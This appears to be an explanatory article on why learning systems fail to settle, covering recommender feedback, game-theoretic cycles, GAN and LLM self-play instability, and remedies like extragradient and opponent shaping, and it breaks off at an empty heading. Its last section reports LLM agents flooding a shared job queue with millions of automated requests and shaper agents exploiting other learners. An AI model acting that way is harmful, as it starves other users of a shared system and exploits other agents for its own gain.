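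The reply is convincing for developers who keep their old data and can afford to train on a growing pool. It doesn't apply to a developer who trains only on the newest web pages, where model-written text may have replaced human writing.

### Which remedies lower the gain?

Random exposure makes recommendations depend less on past behaviour. If 10% of recommendations are random and have no net effect on interest, a gain of 1.1 falls to 0.99, but with μ = 10 the prediction would settle only at 1,000. Making 30% random lowers the gain to 0.77, and the prediction would settle at about 43, but people would see more things they don't want.

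Exploration, which means showing items to learn how people respond to them, has less predictable effects. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, adding a little noise to a system that knew the user's interests made those interests degenerate faster, because the noise helped the system find the items that clicks reinforced most. Larger amounts of noise slowed the degeneration. A steady supply of new items worked better, provided the system showed them. An algorithm that always tried unseen items first almost stopped the drift, even when new items arrived less and less often.

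Another remedy corrects the training data for what people had a chance to see. Suppose 10,000 people visit a site that shows video A to 90% of them and video B to the other 10%, chosen at random. A gets 900 clicks and B gets 200, so retraining on raw clicks would favour A. Dividing each total by the chance of being shown gives 1,000 for A and 2,000 for B, so B is correctly ranked as more popular. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting data can both make users less alike and improve their choices.

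The correction needs a record of how likely each item was to appear, and it can't help with items that the system never shows. Its estimates are also noisy for items that are rarely shown. If only 1% of visitors saw B, the estimate for B would typically be off by about 400. And if exposure changes people's tastes, the correction will accurately measure tastes that the recommender has already altered.

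Slower retraining is a form of smoothing, so it can damp the swings at ε = −1.2 but only delays the runaway at ε = 1.1. Including data from earlier rounds has a similar effect, and *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that it can make retraining converge in more cases. If each retraining gives equal weight to the last two rounds of data, the prediction settles at ε = −1.2 but still runs away at ε = 1.1, growing about 7% a round instead of 10%.

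A recommender can also keep the mix of topics or viewpoints in proportion, which engineers call calibration. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) simulated readers of 40,000 news articles and found that a form of calibration slowed polarization but did not stop it. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

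## Why do learning algorithms circle instead of settling, even in simple games?

A recommender's users may change slowly or not at all, but when two learning algorithms face each other, both keep changing. Proofs that an algorithm will learn the best action usually assume a fixed environment, which neither algorithm has here.

In matching pennies, players A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins a point from B if the choices match, and B wins a point from A if they differ. Suppose B has been playing heads 70% of the time. In A's records, heads earns an average of 0.4 points a round and tails loses 0.4, so A shifts towards heads, which makes tails profitable for B. Once B plays heads only 30% of the time, A loses an average of 0.4 points a round by playing heads, though heads still has the better average in A's records. The records were accurate when A made them, but went out of date because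 A acted on them. Every learner faces this problem, called non-stationarity, when the other players are learning too, and more old data doesn't help.

### The spiral in matching pennies

Let x measure how far A leans towards heads, from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and let y do the same for B. A wins x·y points a round on average and B wins −x·y. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

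In gradient learning, each player takes a small step in the direction that raises its own winnings fastest. That direction is y for A and −x for B, so with a step size of η,

x' = x + η·y and y' = y − η·x.

Squaring both and adding them gives x'² + y'² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 139 steps. The players complete a circle around the equilibrium every 63 steps, and each circle is 37% wider than the last.

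The multipliers of this loop are 1 ± iη. Smoothing can stabilize a loop only if every multiplier has a real part below 1, and here the real part is exactly 1. Halving the step size slows the spiral, so the distance takes about 555 steps to double, but no fixed step size stops it. If the step size shrinks over time as 1/t, the spiral stops widening at 1.92 times the original distance, and the path then circles forever, more and more slowly.

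A's step depends on y, not on x. When B mixes evenly, heads and tails give A the same payoff, so A doesn't correct its own lean, however large. A starts to correct only after B responds to that lean, and by then B has moved past an even mix too.

### Shapley's cycle

Game theorists knew of such cycles long before machine learning made them a practical problem. In fictitious play, a learning rule that George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts the opponent's past choices and plays the best reply to their frequencies. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game that is not zero-sum in which the frequencies keep cycling instead of converging.

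Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores a point if its number is one below the first player's, counting 3 as one below 1. In the only equilibrium, both pick uniformly at random and each scores a third of the time.

If both start at 1, the second player eventually switches to 3. The first player follows to 3, the second moves on to 2, the first follows again, and so on until both are back at 1. Each switch takes longer than the one before because recent moves have to outweigh a longer record. Shapley calculated that the length of each run approaches 1.466 times that of the previous one, so each full cycle of six runs takes about 9.9 times as long as the last. The latest run always makes up about a third of the whole history, so even the long-run frequencies never settle.

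Both players do better in this cycle than at equilibrium. Every round gives one of them a point, whereas at equilibrium a third of the rounds produce no points. Each player's average score swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 0.33 at equilibrium.

Foster and Young show in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that fictitious play can fail even when players want to coordinate. In their examples, players who gradually forget the past and choose with a little randomness eventually coordinate. People seem to fall between Shapley's players and an equilibrium. In the experiments reported in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, pairs of people repeatedly played one of two games with three actions per player. Their choices cycled strongly, but average play stayed close to equilibrium, even in the game where theory predicted unstable learning.

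### From circles to chaos

The spiral in matching pennies widens because the players take finite steps. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies the case where the steps become infinitely small. The learners add up what each action would have earned so far and favour the actions with the highest totals, with a penalty on extreme choices. Gradient learning is one such method.

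In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that mixes all actions, almost every learning path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Two facts prove this. A set of starting points, measured in payoff totals, keeps its volume as it moves, so it can't shrink onto the equilibrium. Another quantity stays constant along each path and prevents the path from escaping. In matching pennies with gradient learning, this quantity is x² + y², so the paths are circles. In zero-sum games, these learners can settle only if there is a single equilibrium and it involves no mixing.

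Finite steps bring back the outward drift. Multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, repeatedly multiplies each action's weight by a factor that is larger for actions with higher payoffs. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that the algorithm moves away from an equilibrium that mixes all actions and towards the boundary, where at least one action has zero probability. This holds even if the players use different step sizes or decrease them over time. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proves the same for any constant step size, and notes that some researchers had expected the algorithm to behave like its continuous version.

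Learning can also be chaotic in rock-paper-scissors. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two learners playing it. Their paths were regular when ties didn't affect the score, but when each tie transferred half a point from one player to the other, four of the five starting points listed in the paper led to chaos. In the most chaotic case, a tiny difference between two starting points would double about every 11 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce.

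Sato and colleagues argue that chaos helps explain why even clever players might never settle. If an opponent's learning follows a regular pattern, a player can predict and exploit it. They therefore conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become too chaotic to predict.

### When is the average good enough?

The players in matching pennies never settle, but their average behaviour can still approach equilibrium. A's leans towards heads and tails cancel out over each circle. B's lean changes by −η·x each step, so after T steps A's average lean is (y₀ − y_T)/(η·T), where y₀ and y_T are B's first and last leans. If y is still between −1 and 1 after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, A's average lean is within 0.02 of zero.

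A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action. If both players' average regret approaches zero in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, show that gradient learners can meet this condition even while they diverge. In games with two actions each, the payoff totals that drive the learners' choices spiral outwards by a constant amount per loop, and the time each loop takes grows in proportion to its distance from the equilibrium. If the first loop takes 60 steps and each later loop takes 60 more than the last, 100 loops take about 300,000 steps. Total regret grows roughly with the number of loops, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

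Someone who wants to compute an equilibrium can let two learners circle and use their average strategies. An average is also enough when many small payoffs add up, but not when single rounds matter. For example, a network that is overloaded half the time and idle the other half may carry a reasonable amount of traffic on average. Sato and colleagues make a similar point about rock-paper-scissors, where the learners' average payoff equals the equilibrium payoff but individual rounds vary more, so a player who dislikes risk would prefer the equilibrium.

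Developers of neural networks usually deploy the latest version, not an average of every version from training. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) presents a method for training language models by having them compete against versions of themselves. The paper acknowledges that its convergence guarantee covers the average over training, while developers evaluate the last model. To use the average strategy, they would have to store many versions and pick one at random each time.

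Low regret guarantees much less outside two-player zero-sum games. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example in which players satisfy the no-regret condition while using only actions that are always worse than some alternative.

### How common is the trouble?

Matching pennies and Shapley's game could be unusual, so researchers have also studied games with random payoffs. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two players 50 actions each and kept the payoffs fixed while the players learned. In each round, every action's score loses a fraction α of its value and gains what the action would have earned. Players choose each action with probability proportional to e^(β·score). The parameter α sets how quickly players forget, and β sets how strongly they favour high scores.

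Learning tended to settle when players forgot quickly and had opposed interests. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, strategies often cycled or became chaotic. In one chaotic run, the probability of an action occasionally spiked between long periods in which it fell as low as 10⁻⁷².

Opposed interests helped even though matching pennies is a game of pure opposition. The multipliers in matching pennies have a real part of exactly 1, and any forgetting pushes it slightly below 1. The theory therefore predicts that when two players have exactly opposed interests, learning settles with any amount of forgetting, however small.

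Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this work to p players. When payoffs are unrelated and each player has a very large number of actions, learning settles on a single fixed point only if

α/β > √(e·(p − 1)), where e is about 2.718.

A player's memory lasts roughly 1/α rounds. With β = 0.01, in the paper's units, learning settles only if memory is shorter than about 60 rounds with two players, 20 with ten and 6 with a hundred. With longer memory, play typically becomes chaotic when the players' interests conflict, but when their interests are aligned they lock in to one of several stable fixed points, depending on where they start.

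The evidence for large groups comes mainly from this theory. Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five players with four actions each, because a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. In the five-player simulations, the theory predicted the limit only roughly. Random payoffs also lack the structure of real markets and networks, and that structure can make learning easier or harder. In one example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, two groups of agents converge when both learn slowly but become unstable or chaotic when both learn faster. Slower learning removes that kind of instability, but it can't remove the spiral in matching pennies.

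### What can no learning rule guarantee?

Changing the learning rule doesn't always solve the problem. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule always leads to a Nash equilibrium, even among games that have only one. A rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy without using the other players' payoffs, though it may use its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies.

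One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each choose between two options. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. At equilibrium, everyone chooses each option half the time.

1. Raising one of player 3's payoffs from 1 to 1.083 creates a new game. Its equilibrium has player 1 choosing the first option 52% of the time, while the others stay at 50%.
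2. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest there.
3. Player 1's rule can't use player 3's payoffs, so it must also leave player 1 at rest at 52% in the original game, where that is a mistake.
4. The same reasoning applies to the other two players, so none of them corrects its own deviations.

This is the same problem A had in matching pennies. For small steps, the real parts of the multipliers average exactly 1, so they can't all be below 1.

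The theorem still allows several ways to reach an equilibrium. Some uncoupled rules converge in special classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games. Others reach a correlated equilibrium, in which players' choices depend on each other, as when drivers follow the same traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium without mixing, if the game has one. This is essentially a search, and it can be impractically slow, since ten players with ten actions each have 10 billion combinations to try.

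Some obstacles remain even when a learning rule can use every player's payoffs. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) studied such rules without randomness or memory. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibria form a closed loop, and no continuous rule of this kind can make the whole loop, and only the loop, the place where players end up. The loop has a hole but the space of all strategies doesn't, and a continuous motion can't pull a solid disc onto its rim without leaving some point behind. For some similar games, the same impossibility holds for approximate equilibria, up to an error of about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

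*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) calls this counterexample "somewhat unsatisfying". A trivial rule that sends everyone straight to one chosen equilibrium always reaches it. This rule falls outside the theorem only because it moves players away from the other equilibria. The paper argues that the more important obstacle is the computing time needed to find any equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues suspected the same for ordinary games. They constructed a rule that converges in such games, but setting it up can take exponential time.

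### Cycles in neural networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a leading method of generating images in the late 2010s, made these cycles a common engineering problem. In a GAN, one network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. A toy GAN is equivalent to the matching pennies game. Suppose all the real data are at 0, the generator puts its output at x, and the discriminator gives any position s a score of y·s. The generator is then trained to raise x·y and the discriminator to lower it. In full-sized GANs, the generator could keep producing one kind of image until the discriminator learned to reject it, and then switch to another.

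Training a program against itself can hide a cycle. If each new version of a rock-paper-scissors program trains only against the previous version, the versions play rock, paper, scissors and then rock again. Each one beats its predecessor, so a chart of those wins looks like steady progress. But the fourth version is identical to the first and loses to the second. Developers can detect the cycle by also testing each new version against versions older than its predecessor.

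*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A program trained against a single opponent typically beat only about 28% of 294 programs written by people. To avoid cycles, the researchers made each new program compete against all the earlier winners. Over many rounds, the programs became better at beating human-written ones they had never faced. As the list of earlier winners grew, each new opponent also changed the training less. Fictitious play averages over the past in a similar way but still cycles in Shapley's example, which suggests that training against earlier winners won't prevent cycles in every game.

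OpenAI made a similar comparison when it trained an attacking model together with the models it attacked. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that the attacker's success dipped whenever a defender adapted. But later attackers did better against nearly all versions of the defender, which indicates progress rather than a cycle.

### Training LLMs together

Recent papers on training LLMs against or alongside each other mostly report failures other than circling. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied why training often collapses in one common setup, where a proposer writes problems and a solver learns by answering them. When the solver's reward depends on agreeing with itself, it can settle on answers that are consistent but wrong, which is a bad attractor rather than a cycle. Giving the proposer access to the correct answers made the collapse faster, because training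 then concentrated on the clean problems that led most quickly to false agreement. A strict filter on which problems entered the training data prevented collapse with every reward tested, and no reward prevented it without the filter.

Noise in the reward can also disrupt learning. *S-SPPO* (2026) found that self-play training degrades a model when the system judging its answers confidently prefers one of two answers that mean the same thing. The model then learns from differences that don't affect the meaning.

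Training can also become unstable when agents share a goal. *Dr. MAS* (2026) trained three LLM agents together to search for information, check it and write an answer. With a standard training method, some updates were far larger than normal, especially for the search agent. These spikes act like sudden increases in the step size, which can destabilize learning. Judging each agent's results against its own average, instead of one shared by all three, reduced the spikes and improved accuracy.

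*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) tries to avoid the instability of GAN-style training by having one model both write the questions and answer them. A single model can still cycle, as the rock-paper-scissors program shows.

The lack of reported cycles in LLM training is weak evidence that they don't occur, because training may end before a slow cycle becomes visible. In matching pennies with η = 0.001, a full cycle takes about 6,283 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps would cover about a sixth of it.

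## Which changes to the learning rule make multi-agent learning settle?

In matching pennies, gradient learners spiral outwards because A's step depends only on B's lean, y, and never on A's own lean, x. Suppose A instead moves in the direction y − β·x and B in the direction −x − β·y, so that each also corrects part of its own lean. Every step then multiplies the distance from equilibrium by

√((1 − ηβ)² + η²).

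With a step size of η = 0.1, this multiplier is 1.005 when β is 0, and it drops below 1 once β exceeds about 0.05, half the step size. Several remedies supply some form of this missing term, but they differ in whether both players have to adopt them and whether one developer has to control the training.

### Looking one step ahead

In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step and works out the best direction from there. It then returns to where it started and takes its real step in that direction. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces the method to a 1976 paper by Korpelevich.

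Suppose x = 1, y = 0 and η = 0.1. The trial step leaves x at 1 and takes y to −0.1. In the real step, A reduces x to 0.99 because B is about to lean towards tails, and B moves y to −0.1. The distance from equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.995. In general, A's real step is η·(y − η·x), so β equals η and the multiplier is √(1 − η² + η⁴). The distance halves in about 139 steps, the same number that plain learning takes to double it.

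The trial step doubles the computation, and A has to know where B's trial step ended. Optimistic gradient descent avoids both problems by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019) describes this as extrapolating from the past. In matching pennies, its multiplier is also about 0.995.

Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, explain that both methods work because they approximate one in which the players use the gradient at the point they will reach after the update. That gradient usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly. Mokhtari et al. prove that the error shrinks geometrically in games like matching pennies, and in zero-sum games where each player's payoff is sufficiently curved in its own choice.

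Guarantees are weaker for zero-sum games in which the players' moves also change the state of the game. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, found that extragradient converged in their experiments on these games, but that the condition convergence proofs normally rely on fails even in an example with one state and two actions per player.

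Outside zero-sum games, learners may settle on a stable outcome that is bad for all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) point out in *COLA* that extragradient learners end up defecting when they play this game repeatedly.

### Learning at different speeds

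In two-timescale learning, A learns much more slowly than B, so B faces an almost fixed opponent and has time to find its best reply. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the condition that makes this easy to analyse, which is that B must settle on a single reply to each fixed strategy of A. A then learns as if B had always finished adjusting.

Matching pennies doesn't meet this condition, because B has no single best reply when A mixes evenly. With steps of 0.01 for A and 1 for B, the multiplier is √(1 + 0.01 × 1), the same as if both used steps of 0.1. The pair still spirals outwards until B reaches its limits of always heads and always tails. But A's swings are only a tenth as wide as B's, so A ends up within about 0.1 of the even mix.

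Daskalakis and colleagues prove a similarly one-sided result for zero-sum games with changing states. On average over training, the slow player's strategies are close to equilibrium, but the theorem gives no such guarantee for the fast player's. Neither player has to see the other's actions, though they must agree beforehand who will be slow. For a target error of 0.1, the slow player's steps in the proof are about 30,000 times smaller than the fast player's, ignoring constants. Daskalakis and colleagues say these rates could almost certainly be improved.

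Agents' owners may find it hard to agree on which agent should learn more slowly. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) suggests that the slower learner benefits most, and if both agents slow down equally, they start circling again.

Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, removed the need to assign roles by having each player follow a rule called "win or learn fast" (WoLF), which is to "learn quickly while losing, slowly while winning". Suppose a player uses steps of 0.2 when losing and 0.05 when winning. While A is ahead, its lean grows slowly and B corrects quickly. A quarter of a circle later, B is ahead and they swap speeds. If the steps are small, each quarter circle multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about √(0.05/0.2), or one half.

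A player needs some way to tell whether it is winning. The version called WoLF-PHC compares the player's current strategy with the running average of its strategies, which requires only the player's own rewards. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) reports that WoLF-PHC converged in rock-paper-scissors, while the same algorithm without the variable learning speed did not.

The theory covers much less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the proof for a related version, WoLF-IGA, applies to games with two players and two actions each. Conitzer and Sandholm add in *AWESOME* that the proof assumes players can observe the probabilities with which others choose their actions, not just the actions themselves. Another version kept oscillating in simulations of Shapley's game in *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics*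 (2014).

### Pulling towards a reference strategy

Regularization adds the missing term directly by penalizing a player for moving away from a reference strategy. If the reference is the even mix and the strength of the pull toward it, β, is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.985.

Players don't normally know the equilibrium, though, and any other reference shifts the point where they settle. Suppose the reference is x = 0.8 and y = 0. With a pull of 0.2, the players settle at about x = 0.03 and y = −0.15, which is 0.157 from equilibrium. If that point becomes the new reference, they settle 0.031 away, and updating the reference again brings them to 0.006 away. A weaker pull would bring them closer to equilibrium with each new reference, but they would take longer to settle each time.

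*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) proves that this procedure reaches the true equilibrium in a class of games that includes all two-player zero-sum games. It also shows that without the pull, learning can keep returning close to where it started, even in games with several moves and hidden information.

DeepMind used the idea to train DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop of three steps:

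1. Change the rewards, so that a player loses points for choosing an action more often than the reference does and gains points when its opponent does so.
2. Train with these rewards until the strategy roughly settles.
3. Make that strategy the new reference.

In a matching pennies example, the reference strategy for both players starts at 99.9% heads. The first pass settles with one player at 89.6% heads and the other at 26.3%, and later passes approach 50%.

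DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, which put it third in the rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier programs. Some of this success came from extra steps that removed unlikely actions and obvious mistakes, so the results don't measure the effect of the pull alone.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that a newer program, Ataraxos, had 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos combines a strong pull with large updates early in training, then reduces both. Larger updates need a stronger pull because, in the matching pennies formula, the pull has to exceed about half the step size. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searches ahead during play.

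Developers already use these methods on LLMs. Most people in a group can prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no answer is best. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) therefore train a model to reach the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to give the preferred answer. Their method, Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), combines extragradient with a pull towards a reference model. Because the game is symmetric, a single model can play both sides.

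The test used a model with 2 billion parameters, with another small model as the judge. The method's best version beat the reference model in 77.4% of comparisons, compared with 72.9% for the best version from any rival method. However, it won only 51–53% of direct comparisons with the strongest rival. Each update also takes two passes instead of one. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also includes a pull, in its case towards the model's own starting point.

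### Do both players have to change?

Both players of matching pennies start at a distance of 1 from equilibrium, and the table shows the distance after one full circle. The basic step is 0.1. In the last column, player B uses plain gradient learning.

| A's rule | Both players use it | Only A uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Extragradient | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Pull of 0.2 towards the even mix | 0.40 | 0.73 |
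| Win or learn fast (0.05 and 0.2) | 0.09 | 0.36 |

If only A looks ahead, the spiral stops widening but the players circle forever. Giving A a variable speed makes them settle even if B changes nothing. So does giving A a pull, provided that the pull exceeds the step size. The numbers depend on the chosen settings, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

A developer who trains both sides can apply any of these rules to both. When the players have separate owners, extragradient is the least practical because the players would have to share their trial steps. DeepNash's rewards also depend on the opponent's probabilities, which a competitor is unlikely to reveal.

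### Training against a population

Population training changes the opponents an agent trains against but keeps the update rule the same. One general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds up a list of strategies. At each step, it finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to strategies on the list, trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against that equilibrium, and adds the new strategy to the list.

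In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the list starts with rock. The best reply is paper, so paper is added. With rock and paper on the list, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, which no strategy can beat, so the process stops instead of going back to rock.

PSRO can also escape Shapley's cycle, because it solves for an equilibrium instead of averaging past play. In any finite game, PSRO eventually stops if every new strategy is a true best reply. However, its list of strategies can become impractically long, and each addition normally takes a whole training run. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses LLMs to write strategies as programs instead of training them.

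Large projects use looser versions. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league that included past versions of its agents and "exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in those agents. The racing agents in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) faced their own past versions 75% of the time. Their other opponents came from 20 fixed strategies, four of which were trained only for fast laps and ignored other racers.

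Perolat and colleagues write in their Stratego paper that training against past versions helps but is hard to tune and lacks theoretical foundations. Such training isn't always necessary. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain self-play to train an agent for a strategy game with hidden information. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A moving average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest version, and it required only one extra network instead of a league.

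Training against a population requires one developer to store the strategies and choose the opponents. After the agent is deployed, its opponents can use any learning rule.

### Anticipating how the other will learn

A player can also account for how its behaviour affects what the other learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), from 2018. A LOLA player predicts the other's next learning step and chooses its own step to do well afterwards.

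In matching pennies, A predicts that its own lean x will change B's lean y by −α·x, where α is B's assumed step size. A's expected payoff is then x·(y − α·x), and its gradient with respect to x is y − 2α·x. With α = 0.1, the −2α·x term pulls A towards the even mix with a strength of 0.2. The pull is half as strong under extragradient, because A predicts B's new position but ignores how its own lean affects it.

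LOLA helps more outside zero-sum games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can learn tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A learner playing against tit-for-tat discovers that it gets more reward by cooperating.

But LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA players meet. Willi and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each player expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can even move players away from a stable fixed point.

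One possible fix is for A to assume that B also uses LOLA, then that B assumes the same of A, and so on. Willi and colleagues measured the mismatch between the players' assumptions in a simple game. Six levels of this reasoning cut the mismatch from 0.08 to 0.000002 when the assumed step size was 0.1, but increased it from 128 to 131,072 when the step size was 1.

COLA trains neural networks to produce updates that are consistent with each other, and it converged at a wider range of step sizes. The COLA paper also proves that consistent updates can still fail to preserve stable fixed points, so inconsistency can't fully explain LOLA's flaw. An earlier method, Stable Opponent Shaping, guarantees convergence to such points but keeps LOLA's wrong assumption about the other player. All three methods need the other player's payoffs and parameters, so in practice one developer usually controls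 both players.

A later method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, makes no assumption about the other player's learning rule. A player using it watches the other player update many times and learns which behaviour leads to good results over the whole period. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to two copies of a small LLM. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game, while the other, the shaper, updated only after every five games.

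Two ordinary learners ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. When one agent used shaping instead, it steered the ordinary learner into a pattern that the shaper could exploit, and it did the same in matching pennies. In games where both players gain by coordinating, shaping improved the joint result. Only one agent has to use shaping, so it can also be used to exploit agents that learn.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) aimed for cooperation that others can't exploit. The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for LLMs, so they used a less demanding method called Advantage Alignment. It makes an agent more likely to take actions that help the other agent if it has recently done better than expected, and less likely if it has done worse. They also had agents play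 against earlier versions of themselves.

In one test, two agents exchanged messages and then divided coins that each valued differently. Agents with ordinary training became greedy and earned 27.5 each per round against copies of themselves. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 against copies of themselves, and agents rewarded for their combined earnings earned 49.9. But against greedy opponents, the agents rewarded for combined earnings earned only 17.5, while their opponents earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 26.2 against greedy opponents, which earned 30.0.

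Without Advantage Alignment, every run became greedy, even with past versions. When the game had no messages, Advantage Alignment also failed without past versions. Even with the full method, two of eight runs settled on greedy play, and when the researchers tried another model family without retuning, all three runs broke down into malformed text. Training also requires data on how well each action worked out for the other agent, so separate companies would have to share that data.

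Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) avoid that requirement in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played half of their prisoner's dilemma games against other learners and half against random fixed strategies, without knowing which they faced. The agents learned to cooperate, but they defected if the researchers identified the opponent for them or removed the fixed strategies.

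The explanation combines shaping with learning at two speeds. To cope with unknown opponents, an agent has to adapt within a game, using what it has seen so far. An opponent can exploit this by learning, through slower weight updates, to push the agent into one-sided cooperation. When two agents both do this, each moves the other towards cooperating, and training then strengthens the habit. The experiment used small networks rather than LLMs, and only two-player games. Each agent can learn from its own rewards alone, but someone still has to supply the mix of opponents.

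## What happens when LLM agents compete for a shared resource?

LLM agents usually keep the same weights during a task, so nobody can change their learning rule partway through. Their behavior as a group depends on the model, the instructions, what each agent has read, and the rules of the system they share.

### The flooded job queue

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

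A small example shows why agents don't hold back. A system accepts 100 jobs an hour, picked at random from all requests, and ten agents send ten requests each, so each gets about ten jobs. If one agent doubles its requests, it gets about 18 jobs and the others drop to about nine. Once all of them double, each is back to about ten, with the same reason to double again. This runaway stops only when the agents' programs reach their top speed. Backoff helped to end congestion collapse on the early internet, but an agent that backs off alone loses jobs to the others, so the rule has to apply to all of them.

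### Copies of one model choose alike

The agents also behaved alike when they had nothing to compete for. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave a new code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents free to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

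Two copies of a model differ only in their context and the software around them, so they tend to act alike in the same situation, synchronizing without a shared clock. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Still, an outage or a sudden price change could put thousands of them in the same situation at once.

Identical choices can also bring a group to a standstill. In the dining philosophers problem from computer science, five agents sit around a table with five forks, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the left fork at the same moment, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this problem to LLM agents. When five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash acted at the same time, they got stuck in 90% of episodes, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random.

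Several changes brought Gemini's rate of getting stuck down to zero: taking turns, a prompt to sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork, a fixed grabbing order that differed between neighbours, and three rounds of discussion before each move. A single round of discussion barely helped, leaving the rate at 87%. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 episodes. Even when taking turns, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck 60% of the time, largely because they kept waiting.

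### The El Farol bar problem

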